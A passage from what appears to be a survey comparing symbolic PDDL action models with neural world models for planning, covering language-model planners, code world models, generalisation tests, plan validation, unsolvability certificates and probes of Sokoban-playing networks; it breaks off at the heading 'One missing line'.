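These results also seem to conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, whose direct planners failed at 30 blocks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 blocks-world problems from a set with up to 477 blocks. It is a stronger model than Gemini 3 Flash, and it received the problems in PDDL, so it already had a symbolic model and only had to search with it.

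In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of planning improve with scale by giving open models of up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about PDDL problems. Larger models, and models that reasoned at length, were better at telling which actions are possible and what they change. They improved little at finding landmarks or deciding whether a fact is reachable. A planner can test for many landmarks quickly with the delete relaxation, which is a good reason to combine language models with planners. It is unclear whether the largest models have the same weakness.

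Many planners also guarantee something that a language model does not, however accurate it is. Given enough time and memory, they will find a plan if one exists, and some will find the shortest one. Corrêa and colleagues say that planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal. Planners also need far less computing power, often only seconds on one processor core. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that solved 157 of the problems, needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory.

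For a single small problem, though, a language model can use fewer tokens by planning directly. In the PDDLCoder tests, writing the plan directly took about 7,400 output tokens per problem, while producing PDDL took 32,800 and about 70 times as much input. Formalising makes more sense when the user has many problems in one domain and can reuse the file.

### World models as program code

A language model can also write the action model in an ordinary programming language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early example, WorldCoder (2024), in which a language model writes Python functions for the transitions and rewards and revises them as the agent gains experience. The Python interpreter runs these functions whenever the agent needs a prediction. Zhang and colleagues' coding agent, described earlier, had a simpler task because its environment's source code already existed.

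Later systems changed how the program is written and used. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), in GIF-MCTS a language model edits an environment program while a search keeps the versions that best explain recorded transitions. The survey notes that this repeated writing and testing can take a lot of computation. *Mind-Studio* (2026) uses a shorter loop for games that hide information from the player. It tests the program on recordings set aside for that purpose, returns up to 20 wrong predictions to the language model and asks for a local correction, at most three times.

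Board games suit this approach because their rules are short and exact. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a language model turned the rules of Connect Four and some sample games into a Python program, which Monte Carlo tree search then used to choose moves. The search won 29–1 against the same language model choosing moves directly. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total. The program predicted every tested transition correctly, but it could still be wrong in positions the test did not cover.

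Physical control is harder. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) compares code models on four control tasks, including moving a cube and pushing a block. In the task with a jointed arm, repeatedly revising the program revealed the limit on how far the elbow could bend, which let every language model tested reach the highest score possible with the planner used. As a baseline, planning with a null program succeeded in 69 percent of the cube trials but in none of the block-pushing trials, so a high score on the cube task is only modest evidence of a good model.

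Python can express almost anything, including rules that are awkward in basic PDDL. Suppose a tower may have at most five blocks:

```
def stack(state, x, y):
    if state.held != x or not state.is_clear(y) or state.height(y) >= 5:
        return None        # the action is not possible
    return state.place(x, on=y)
```

A person can read this function easily, but a planner that can only call it must treat it as a black-box simulator. If stack(A,C) returns None, the planner cannot determine which of the three conditions failed. It also loses the heuristics and invariants that planners compute from PDDL. These include a quick way to detect some unsolvable problems, because a goal that is unreachable in the delete relaxation is also unreachable in the real problem. Software can analyse simple functions like this one, but no method works for every Python program. A Python function may also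 run forever, which a PDDL action cannot do.

Some of this loss is recoverable. Tree search and width-based search need the code only to return the next state, and Tuisov and colleagues showed that a language model can read the code and write a heuristic for it. Another option is to combine PDDL and Python. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes TheoryCoder, which plans the main steps with PDDL actions and models the detailed transitions with Python functions written by a language model. The planner can then analyse the PDDL part as usual, but the plan works only if the Python functions can carry out each step.

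## Which kind of model carries over to new situations?

The effort or data that goes into an action model pays off best if the model still works after something changes. Five kinds of change need separate treatment, because a model can cope with one and fail at another. The table applies them to the blocks world and compares a correct PDDL domain with a neural model that works from camera images:

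| Change | Example | With a correct PDDL domain | What the neural model must have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | C on A instead of A on C | The user changes one line of the instance | What actions do in states that the old goal rarely led to |
| More objects | Twenty blocks instead of three | The user lists the new objects and atoms | A rule that applies to any block, in a format that accepts more of them |
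| New layout | Different towers at the start | The user lists the new atoms | Predictions for arrangements missing from the training data |
| New dynamics | Glass blocks, on which nothing may stand | Someone has to add a predicate and a precondition | The new rule, usually from new recordings |
| New appearance | Dim light, or blocks of another colour | No help, because the domain contains no images | An encoder that ignores the difference |

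The first three changes do not affect the domain file, because the goal, the objects and the initial state all belong to the instance. This advantage depends on the domain being correct. Suppose an algorithm learned stack only from recordings in which the lower block stood on the table. It would keep ontable(y) as a precondition, and its domain would fail on any problem that needs a tower of three blocks. A learned symbolic model can therefore overfit its training data, as a neural one can.

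### New goals and unfamiliar behaviour

A new goal usually calls for new behaviour, but a neural model has mostly been trained on behaviour that served the old goal. He and colleagues found that MuZero's predictions get worse for unfamiliar policies. The pattern held across all 256 possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It also held across sequences of four actions in Breakout and in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing.

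They also saved each agent's model at several points in training and used it to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later, better policies. This is a problem for planning, which is meant to find a policy better than the current one.

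To test the model without guidance from the policy network, He and colleagues made the search treat all actions alike and replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model. In Cart Pole, this search did much worse with the learned model than with the true environment. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely with the learned model.

Nobody changed the goal in these experiments, so they test a condition for transfer to new goals rather than the transfer itself. They also cover only MuZero, in three deterministic environments. He et al. suspect that models trained to reconstruct observations would generalise better from little data, but they did not test this. A correct schema for stack is as accurate for a plan nobody would choose as for the best one.

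### A model for every instance, but not a solution

A plan for three blocks is useless for twenty, even though the same schemas describe both. The planner has to search again for each instance, and the search can get much harder as the number of objects grows. Planning researchers therefore also look for general policies, which Bonet and Geffner define as policies that solve all instances of a domain. For goals of the form on(x,y), one can write such a policy by hand:

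1. If the gripper holds a block other than x, put it on the table.
2. If the gripper holds x, stack it on y if y is clear, and otherwise put it on the table.
3. If the gripper is empty and x or y is covered, unstack the top block of a tower that covers one of them.
4. If the gripper is empty and both are clear, pick up x.

The agent stops once x is on y. In the three-block problem, these rules produce the usual four-step plan, and they work for any number of blocks without search. Researchers have long tried to learn such policies as logical rules.

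Neural networks can also represent general policies if their structure is based on the objects in each problem. Action schema networks, which Sam Toyer and colleagues introduced in 2018, contain a small module for each instantiated action and each atom. The actions' preconditions and effects determine which modules are connected, and modules from the same schema share their weights. A problem with eight blocks needs 128 action modules in each layer and one with twenty blocks needs 800, but both networks use the same four sets of weights per layer for these modules. Weights trained on small instances can therefore be used on large ones. The policy is subsymbolic, although the connections between modules come from a symbolic model.

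Graph neural networks do something similar with one node per object. In each round, the network updates each object's vector using messages from the objects that share an atom with it. According to *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024), practically all the neural networks used to learn general policies are graph networks or variants of them.

One known limit of these networks is that information travels only one atom per round. If twenty blocks stand on A and the network runs for ten rounds, no information about A reaches the top block. The network then cannot distinguish this block from the top of an irrelevant tower of the same height, and may unstack the wrong tower. More rounds would solve this problem.

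More rounds do not help a graph network tell two situations apart if every object has the same kinds of neighbours in both. Suppose a building has six rooms, each with two doors and one robot, and all six robots have to meet in one room. The doors could connect the rooms in a single ring of six or in two separate rings of three. The robots can meet after nine moves in total in the single ring, but they can never all meet in the two separate rings. In both buildings, however, every room contains one robot and borders two rooms that each contain one robot. A standard graph network must therefore give both buildings the same value, no matter how many rounds it runs.

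Such a network can distinguish only what a logical formula with two variables and counting can express, and finding a ring of three takes three variables. A network that keeps a vector for every triple of objects can tell the buildings apart, but with 100 objects it needs a million vectors. A scheme from the 2024 paper has the same power but stores vectors only for pairs, so it needs 10,000. Some domains, such as Sokoban, still require search.

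### What does a success rate of 80 percent mean?

In the tutorial by Bonet and Geffner, Geffner asks what an 80 percent success rate means when 100 percent is feasible. We can't tell from the figure what the learner got right and what it got wrong. Suppose a learned blocks policy fails only when block y is covered. It scores 80 percent if y is covered in a fifth of the test problems, and zero if y is covered in all of them. The score therefore depends on the test problems as well as the policy.

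Geffner recommends aiming for nearly perfect learning, or else finding a logical reason why that is impossible. The work on DIAS followed this advice when it traced failures in the satellite domain to actions that violated the method's assumptions. Geffner also argues that a learning method that isn't robust in classical planning, where the problems are clear-cut, won't be robust elsewhere.

This standard fits problems with exact rules and certain outcomes. If a gripper drops a quarter of the blocks it stacks and gets no second attempt, the best possible success rate is 75 percent. In most robot tasks nobody knows the best achievable rate, so researchers can do little more than compare averages. A rate that sounds high can still be too low for long tasks. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time completes ten independent jobs in a row only about 11 percent of the time.

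### Neural models with separate objects

Object-centric models are designed to extend the advantage of schemas to camera images. They divide the latent state into slots, ideally one for each object, and apply the same network to every slot. *Learning Interactive World Model for Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces FIOC-WM, an object-centric model that also predicts which objects will affect each other. A high-level policy chooses the next interaction, such as one between an arm and a kettle, and a low-level policy carries it out.

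In one test, a simulated robot arm learned tasks with three objects and then faced six and eight, with no further training of FIOC-WM's world model. The table gives success rates:

| System | Separate objects? | World model? | 3 objects (training) | 6 objects | 8 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIOC-WM | Yes | Yes | 93% | 81% | 70% |
| EIT | Yes | No | 94% | 77% | 62% |
| DreamerV3 | No | Yes | 96% | 54% | 44% |
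| TD-MPC2 | No | Yes | 97% | 62% | 53% |

The systems without separate objects did slightly better on the training task but much worse with more objects. EIT has no world model, but its performance fell far less than DreamerV3's, so dividing the scene into objects seems to matter more here than having a world model. The same paper's ablation on another set of tasks is less clear. Replacing the predicted interactions with a network that connects every object to every other lowered FIOC-WM's performance by 18 percentage points on familiar tasks and by the same amount on new combinations. Modelling interactions therefore helped no more on new combinations than on familiar tasks.

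Two other papers support the same conclusion. In *EC-Diffuser* (2024), an object-centric policy trained to push three cubes to their goals could then push up to six. *Slot-MPC* (2026) also represents objects separately, but it plans at run time instead of using a fixed policy, so that the agent can adapt to situations it has not seen. On simulated manipulation tasks, it outperformed models without separate object representations.

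All these systems lose accuracy as objects are added, whereas a correct PDDL domain does not. But the tasks involve pushing and grasping with continuous movements, which PDDL describes poorly. People also set FIOC-WM's number of slots to the number of objects plus two, which gives the model some information about how many objects there are.

Another test is whether a model can handle new combinations of familiar properties. Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025), in *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, trained an object-centric model called DLPWM on seven combinations of shape and colour, such as a red cube, and tested it on two others. Its predictions remained good on the new combinations, about as good as DreamerV3's. But when they trained a policy on the model's latent states for an ordinary cube-lifting task, the policy learned to reach the cube but struggled to grasp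 and lift it, and did worse than DreamerV3's.

The researchers suspect that the model fails to represent the objects separately when they touch. The numbers describing the cube began to change when the arm was close to it but not yet touching. The study shows that good predictions do not guarantee good control, but it does not show how such policies generalise, because the researchers ran each configuration only twice and reported no policy results for the new shapes and colours.

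*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compares encoders on questions about pictures, with no actions involved. Encoders that represent objects separately did better on the harder unseen combinations, and also when data or computing power was limited. Ordinary encoders could match or sometimes beat them on the easier combinations, but typically only with large, varied training data and a bigger network to process their output. Perhaps object structure mainly saves data and computation on easier problems and matters more on harder ones.

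### New layouts and new rules

The most direct comparison of symbolic and neural models on changed layouts and dynamics comes from Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*. Their concept-grounded world model, or CGWM, has a neural encoder and a symbolic transition function. The encoder looks at an image and assigns a truth value between 0 and 1 to statements such as "the agent is in this cell". Hand-written rules then compute the next state. The researchers compared CGWM with the purely neural LeWorldModel on two games:

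- In Ice Slider, the agent slides across an eight-by-eight grid until it hits a rock or the edge, and has to stop on the goal.
- In Two Rooms, the agent has to step on a button to open a door, avoid lava, and reach a goal in the other room.

The encoder is the only part of CGWM that learns, and it trains without labels for what is in each cell. Each recording of Two Rooms has three yes-or-no labels: whether the agent ever reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava, and whether the door opened. The rest of the training information comes from the written rules. For example, if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, and the cell to its right does not contain the door, that cell must be a wall.

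CGWM trains on such rules using fuzzy logic, in which "and" multiplies two truth values and "or" turns a and b into a + b − ab. Suppose a recording has two steps, and at each step the encoder gives a value of 0.5 to the statement that the agent is on the goal. The statement that the agent reaches the goal at some point joins the two steps with "or", so its value is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. If the label is yes, training pushes this value towards 1.

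This training can go wrong because the encoder can satisfy the rule about walls by reporting no agent anywhere. A rule whose condition is never met cannot be broken. Andreoni and colleagues prevented this by letting each such rule adjust only its conclusion. Without this safeguard, the encoder's F1 score in Two Rooms fell from 1.00 to 0.25, where 1 means it found every true fact and no false ones.

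CGWM plans by encoding the first image and then using only its rules to optimise a whole sequence of actions by gradient ascent. The experiment gave LeWorldModel several advantages. It received a reward signal for every frame, trained for about four times as many steps, and was given a new image every five actions. It also used a separate model for each of the three training versions of Two Rooms, while CGWM used a single encoder for all of them.

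They first measured how well each model kept track of the agent and the door in Two Rooms as it predicted further ahead. For LeWorldModel, they trained a simple linear reader to extract these facts from the latent state. The table gives F1 scores:

| Training recordings | Model | Current image | 10 steps ahead | 20 steps ahead | 40 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | CGWM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
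| 3,200 | LeWorldModel | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 50 | CGWM | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 50 | LeWorldModel | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Both models recognised the current image perfectly. LeWorldModel's errors came from its learned dynamics and were larger with less data. This version of LeWorldModel kept one latent vector for each grid cell. The original design, which compresses the whole image into a single vector, scored close to zero after ten steps even with 3,200 recordings. A neural model can therefore get much of the benefit of structure without symbols.

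The planning results differ more. These are the shares of test problems solved:

| Test | CGWM | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Two Rooms with a button and a door, no lava | 100% | 37.8% |
| Two Rooms with a periodic door | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100% | 69.1% |
| Ice Slider, only as many moves as the shortest plan | 100% | 3.6% |

In the simplest version of Two Rooms, without a button or lava, both models solved nearly every problem. LeWorldModel did well on problems with short solutions, but almost never succeeded when the shortest plan took more than 15 actions. In the strict version of Ice Slider, where one wasted move means failure, its success rate fell from 69.1 to 3.6 percent. This suggests that it had often reached the goal by a detour, correcting its course whenever it received a new image.

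To test a changed layout, the researchers increased the number of lava cells from 6 to 18 without retraining either model. CGWM solved 88.4 percent of these problems, while LeWorldModel rarely reached the goal. CGWM's encoder classifies each cell using only that cell's pixels, so the arrangement of the lava doesn't affect it.

The periodic door changes the dynamics. Once the agent has pressed the button, the door opens and closes at every step and crushes an agent standing in it. Andreoni and colleagues replaced CGWM's transition rules with new ones and left its encoder unchanged. LeWorldModel received neither the new rules nor recordings of the new door. The gap between 94.9 and 7.2 percent therefore measures the benefit of having information about the change. A fairer test of the neural model would have trained it on some examples of the new door first.

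The same reservation applies to the whole study. CGWM, the symbolic model, was given complete and correct rules for worlds without chance or hidden information, while LeWorldModel, the subsymbolic one, had to learn the dynamics from recordings. The results are good evidence of the value of exact rules, but they give little indication of how a symbolic model learned from the same recordings would have done.

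Correct rules are also not enough if the encoder misreads the image. A third system, NeSy-MM, had the same rules and labels as CGWM but was trained differently, and its encoder often misplaced the agent or the door. In Two Rooms, it scored only 0.51 on these facts in the current image and 0.42 after 40 steps, because the rules carried its initial mistakes forward.

Geffner's question also applies to CGWM's 88.4 percent, since every test problem had a solution. The other 11.6 percent probably failed because of the planner rather than the model. In the lava-filled rooms, only the agent's position and the door can change, so a grid of 9 by 15 cells has at most 270 states. A breadth-first search with the same rules would search them almost instantly and find a plan whenever the encoder had read the first image correctly. Andreoni and colleagues chose gradient ascent instead because they want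 to extend the method to models that also contain continuous quantities.

### New appearance

Written rules do not help when only the appearance of the world changes. A PDDL domain for blocks is equally valid in bright and dim light, but the program that extracts atoms from the camera image may not work equally well in both. If a shadow makes it miss clear(C) in the three-block problem, the planner will find no plan that puts A on C. The extracted state has no block on C, so there is nothing to unstack, and no other action can make C clear. The tests of CGWM did not cover this kind of change, because all the versions of Two Rooms used the same graphics.

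Neural models are vulnerable as well. Park and colleagues trained agents on clean images and tested them with seven kinds of visual change, including new backgrounds, different lighting and shifted cameras. They argue that models with latent rollouts suffer twice, because the encoder produces an unfamiliar latent state and the dynamics network then makes the error worse at each step. The table shows average scores on simulated movement tasks (the DeepMind Control Suite) and robot manipulation tasks (Robosuite):

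| Method | World model? | Training against visual changes? | Movement | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2 | No | Only small image shifts | 626 | 41 |
| SRM | No | Yes | 752 | 92 |
| TD-MPC2 | Yes | No | 599 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | Yes | No | 635 | 64 |
| VIGOR | Yes | Yes | 778 | 132 |

VIGOR is TD-MPC2 with extra training. It overlays other pictures on half of the training images and requires the model to predict the same latent states from these as from nearly clean images. Simply overlaying pictures on all the images gave 48 percent of VIGOR's score on the movement tasks.

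The scores only partly support the idea that world models are especially fragile. DrQ-v2, which has no world model, did about as badly as TD-MPC2 and no better than DreamerV3. Training against visual changes made a larger difference than whether an agent had a world model.

Encoders pretrained on large collections of photographs can also help models handle unfamiliar conditions. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) reports that an object-centric model built on such features planned more reliably than LeWorldModel under these conditions, provided that its slots matched the objects well. But DINO-WM, which uses similar features without slots, was about as robust, so the pretrained features probably account for much of the improvement. Using them can make planning slower, and DINO-WM plans far more slowly than LeWorldModel.

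Pretrained visual features do not improve every system. In the FIOC-WM experiments, adding them to DreamerV3 raised its success rates on three sets of tasks by two to four percentage points. TD-MPC2 gained one point on one set and lost two and four on the others. None of these tasks involved a change of appearance, so the results don't show whether the features help a system handle one.

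## Can people read, check and correct each kind of model?

Interpretability, which Núñez-Molina and colleagues count as a strength of symbolic methods, covers several tasks, and a model that makes one of them easy can make another hard. The table applies four of them to the three-block problem, in which B stands on A and the goal is to have A on C:

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Reading the model | When can the gripper pick up A? |
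| Checking a plan | Does it work to pick up A at once and stack it on C? |
| Explaining a choice | Why put B on the table instead of on C? |
| Changing one fact | C turns out to be made of glass, so nothing may stand on it |

A person can read, check and correct a hand-written PDDL domain, and can use it to explain a plan. The schema for picking up a block x has the precondition clear(x), which means that nothing is on x. The gripper therefore cannot pick up A while B is on it, and a plan that starts by picking up A fails. To explain why B should go on the table, a planner can find the shortest plan that puts B on C instead. That plan has six steps rather than four, because the gripper has to take B off C again.

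For the glass block, the engineer adds a predicate, glass, and gives the stack schema one more precondition, (not (glass ?y)). The other schemas stay the same. Some earlier results also stay valid. An extra precondition can only remove transitions, so states that were unreachable remain unreachable. Removing a precondition can make them reachable.

### Checking a plan with VAL

*VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a program that checked several thousand plans for the 2002 planning competition. VAL starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions, applies its effects and finally tests the goal. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), it returns an error if an action is impossible or the final state does not match the goal. If the plan is to pick up A and stack it on C, VAL stops at the first action because clear(A) is false.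 VAL also suggests repairs, a feature Howey and colleagues wanted for a space operations project where people helped write the plans.

Checking is harder when quantities change continuously. One condition in the paper requires t⁴ − 3t + 1 to stay above zero while t runs from 0 to 3. The value is 1 at t = 0 and 73 at t = 3, but about −0.44 at t = 0.5, so a program that tested only the end points would approve a plan that fails. VAL has to look for zeros between the end points, and its developers restricted the expressions it accepts so that it can find them all.

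A validator can also contain mistakes. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) presents a validator for plans with durations and a proof, checked by the program Isabelle/HOL, that the validator follows a formal definition of the planning language. The proof does not show that a domain file describes the real blocks correctly. If the file omits the precondition clear(x), as in the earlier example, every correct validator will accept the faulty plan.

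### Proving that no plan exists

A plan is easy to check because a program can carry it out step by step. The claim that no plan exists concerns every possible sequence of actions. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, let a planner support this claim with a certificate, which describes a set of states. If C is glass, the set could contain all states in which C is glass and A is not on C. A separate program then makes three checks:

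1. The initial state is in the set.
2. No goal state is in the set.
3. No action leads out of the set. Only stack(A,C) could put A on C, and its new precondition forbids this, while no action changes what C is made of.

An agent that starts in the set can never leave it, so it never reaches the goal. In Sokoban, the player cannot pull boxes, so the same argument applies to a box against an outer wall when its target is not along that wall. A program can prove an invariant, such as the rule that the gripper never holds two blocks, by applying only checks 1 and 3 to the states that obey the rule.

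Eriksson and colleagues tested certificates of unsolvability with two versions of a standard planner. One version found 212 problems unsolvable and produced certificates for 136 of them, and the checking program confirmed 123 within its limits on time and memory. The other version found 223 problems unsolvable and produced certificates for 191, and the program confirmed 155 within those limits. None of the certificates turned out to be wrong.

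*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar argument to prove that no cheaper plan exists. Its invariants cover the cost so far as well as the state. For the three blocks, let h be the distance given by the pattern database described earlier. The invariant is that the cost so far plus h is at least 4. It holds at the start, when the cost is 0 and h is 4. Each action adds 1 to the cost and lowers h by at most 1, so the invariant remains true. In a goal state h is 0, so the cost must be at least 4.

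Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, note that the length of certificates grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. They translate problems with durations into a formalism that already has a program for producing and checking certificates. A mistake in the translation would make the certificate worthless, so they also prove the translation correct in Isabelle/HOL.

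A certificate that passes a program's check may not help a person much. *Why Couldn't You do that?* describes methods that use simplified versions of an unsolvable problem to find reasons short enough for people to understand. In the glass example, a simplified version could ignore everything except what stands on C, and the reason would be that nothing can stand on C.

All of these proofs are about the model, not the physical world. A proof that the gripper never holds two blocks does not cover two blocks that have stuck together if the model leaves out sticking.

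### Symbolic models that people cannot easily read

Even a correct model with sensible names can be hard to understand. The rules of Sokoban fit into a few schemas, but deciding whether a level has a solution is PSPACE-complete, so a person can read the rules without seeing everything they imply. A domain with hundreds of schemas would be too long for most people to read. Zhang and colleagues' coding agent wrote policies as programs, which can be hard to understand for the same reasons.

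Learned models can also have predicates without meaningful names, as in SIFT, where one learned version of stack contains the atom p80. Planners, VAL and proofs of invariants still work, because none of them depends on predicate names. But a person will struggle to explain a plan in terms of p80, or to find the right line to edit when something changes.

### Probes and interventions

A neural model has no text to read, but if it has a decoder, as DreamerV3 does, a person can run a plan through the model and look at the predicted images. This is a useful check on that plan, but it proves nothing about other plans and doesn't show what the prediction depends on.

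To look for a particular fact, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the latent state z as input. A linear probe for clear(C) calculates w · z + b and predicts that C is clear if the result is above zero. Researchers fit w and b to examples with known answers, so a probe can detect only facts that someone thought to look for.

A successful probe shows that the latent state contains the fact, but the network may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers add a multiple of w to z, so that the probe classifies C as clear, and check whether the network behaves as if C were clear.

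*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains this distinction with a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes could reconstruct the board from the network's internal state. They failed on a network with random weights, so the information must have come from training. When researchers altered the internal representation of the board, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Linear probes worked well only when discs were labelled "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white, so the obvious human description did not fit the network best.

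### Planning inside networks that play Sokoban

Researchers have taken this approach furthest with DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a network design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learns to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board and updates them three times before each move.

Some of the behaviour of a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban resembles planning. The network solves more levels when it has extra time before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network represents its own moves about 50 steps ahead. It also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

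Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether DRC plans, which they define as forming plans, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on them. They trained one set of linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. They trained another set to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe was given only one layer's 32 numbers for the square, yet did far better than a similar probe that was given the board itself.

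Together, these predictions form a map of planned routes. In some levels, routes grew forwards from a box and backwards from a target. In others, the network replaced a blocked route with a longer one that worked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the maps became more accurate as the network kept computing. The maps and the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time emerged together during training.

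For the interventions, they built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 more in which it could push a box along either. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Layer changed | Agent's route | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route | Box's route, random vectors |
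|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network acts on the plans the probes find. Random vectors also succeeded in about 30 percent of cases in most of these tests, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the network. The evidence that the network evaluates plans is weaker because it consists mainly of selected examples.

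Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went on to examine the weights. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network, each of which holds one number per square, and found parts of planned routes in 59 of them. One channel, for example, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. The network builds its routes as follows:

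1. The image of the board activates a few squares next to boxes and targets.
2. Weights between the channels extend each route by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same weights pass back along a route until it disappears.
4. If two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

The weights in step 2 encode where a push in each direction leads, so they form part of an action model. This may be why Núñez-Molina and colleagues list DRC among the methods that learn such a model, although Bush and colleagues call DRC model-free.

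To test their account, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the 59 route channels had stored from earlier steps, which reduced the solve rate by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent, compared with 41.3 percent for 37 randomly chosen route channels. They also tried to change the agent's next move. Changing the channels for box routes worked in 86.3 percent of cases, compared with 82.5 percent using a probe. For the agent's own route, changing the channels worked in 53.2 percent of cases and using a probe in 20.7 percent. They conclude that the probes rely partly on channels that correlate with the plan but do not cause the agent's moves.

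They could even improve the network by hand. It had trained on 10-by-10 boards, and multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level. The glass example requires much more than this. Most interventions change the latent state, which is like changing an atom in the current situation. To add a new rule, someone would have to find and change the right weights without spoiling the rest, and 21 of the 96 channels are still unexplained.

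Sokoban is also a favourable case for locating a network's plan, because the DRC network keeps separate numbers for each square. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks of this design. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in another game and another type of network, but leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in any environment.

This kind of analysis takes a lot of expert work, though AI systems can now do some of it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked them whether it forms plans. Without internet access, the agents recovered an average of 75.8 percent of the 11 main findings of the study by Bush and colleagues. They did better with probes than with interventions, and they missed that the network searches in two directions.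 The study had been public for over a year, so the language models may have seen it in training. But other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2 percent of the findings, so memory probably explains little of the result.

### Do language models trained on plans recover the action model?

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, trained Gemma 2 9B, a small language model from 2024, on plans for moving three to five blocks and for a delivery problem. The training text gave the goal, the initial state and the actions, but usually not the states in between. The trained models solved about 99 percent of new problems of the same size.

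Linear probes of the models' internal activations distinguished possible from impossible actions almost perfectly. Probes for individual atoms predicted perfectly whether the gripper was empty but predicted on(x,y), the atom that blocks-world goals specify, poorly. This may be partly because any particular on(x,y) is rarely true, which leaves few positive examples for training the probe.

The researchers also compared the probabilities that the models gave to different actions. The table shows how often a model ranked every possible action above every impossible one in the blocks world, and how often it reached the goal on problems with more blocks than in training:

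| Training plans | All possible actions ranked first | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random actions that never return to an earlier state | 36% | 53% | 6% |
| Plans from a planner | 9% | 59% | 14% |

The models that ranked actions best reached no goals in problems with six or more blocks. Their training plans had only two to five actions, and larger problems usually need longer plans. The low score in the last row is less serious than it looks, because training on efficient plans does not teach a model to favour actions that are possible but useless.

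Probes could still distinguish possible from impossible actions in problems with six to ten blocks, even in the models that reached no goals. The models therefore contained this information, but Emami and colleagues did not use interventions to test whether the models relied on it. The rules that Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner extracted from their transformers are better evidence that a network has recovered an action model, because a planner could use those rules to solve problems.

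### Symbols for communication

Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* that an AI system that works with people needs a symbolic interface, whether or not it needs symbols for its own reasoning, because people rely on symbols to communicate. On this view, a robot with a neural model of the blocks should still be able to explain that it moved B to clear A, and to accept the advice that C is made of glass.

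Readable labels may not match what the system computes. The Sokoban probes had clear labels but relied partly on the wrong channels. Without its safeguard, Andreoni and colleagues' encoder could learn never to report an agent, so the label "agent" would have no connection to the image.

Labels can mislead in PDDL too. If an engineer swapped the names "clear" and "ontable" throughout a domain and its instances, the planner would find the same plans, but a reader would be misled. The reader could discover the swap by studying the schemas, because the planner uses those same schemas. An explanation of a neural model is a separate description of the network, so researchers have to test whether it is accurate.

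Some AI safety proposals depend on an explicit model. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", in which a program proves that an AI system meets a safety specification relative to a world model. People could then check the proof independently. One objection is that the world model may be wrong. A proof that a robot will never stack anything on glass does not protect a glass block C if the model lists C as wood.

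## What happens when the model is wrong?

A faulty action model can lead a planner to a plan that fails, or keep it from finding one that would work. In a symbolic model, one wrong line causes the same error every time the planner uses it. In a neural model, the errors are often small at each step but build up over a rollout. Search can make both kinds of error worse, because a planner picks the plan that looks best, and an error can make a plan look better than it is.

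### One missing line

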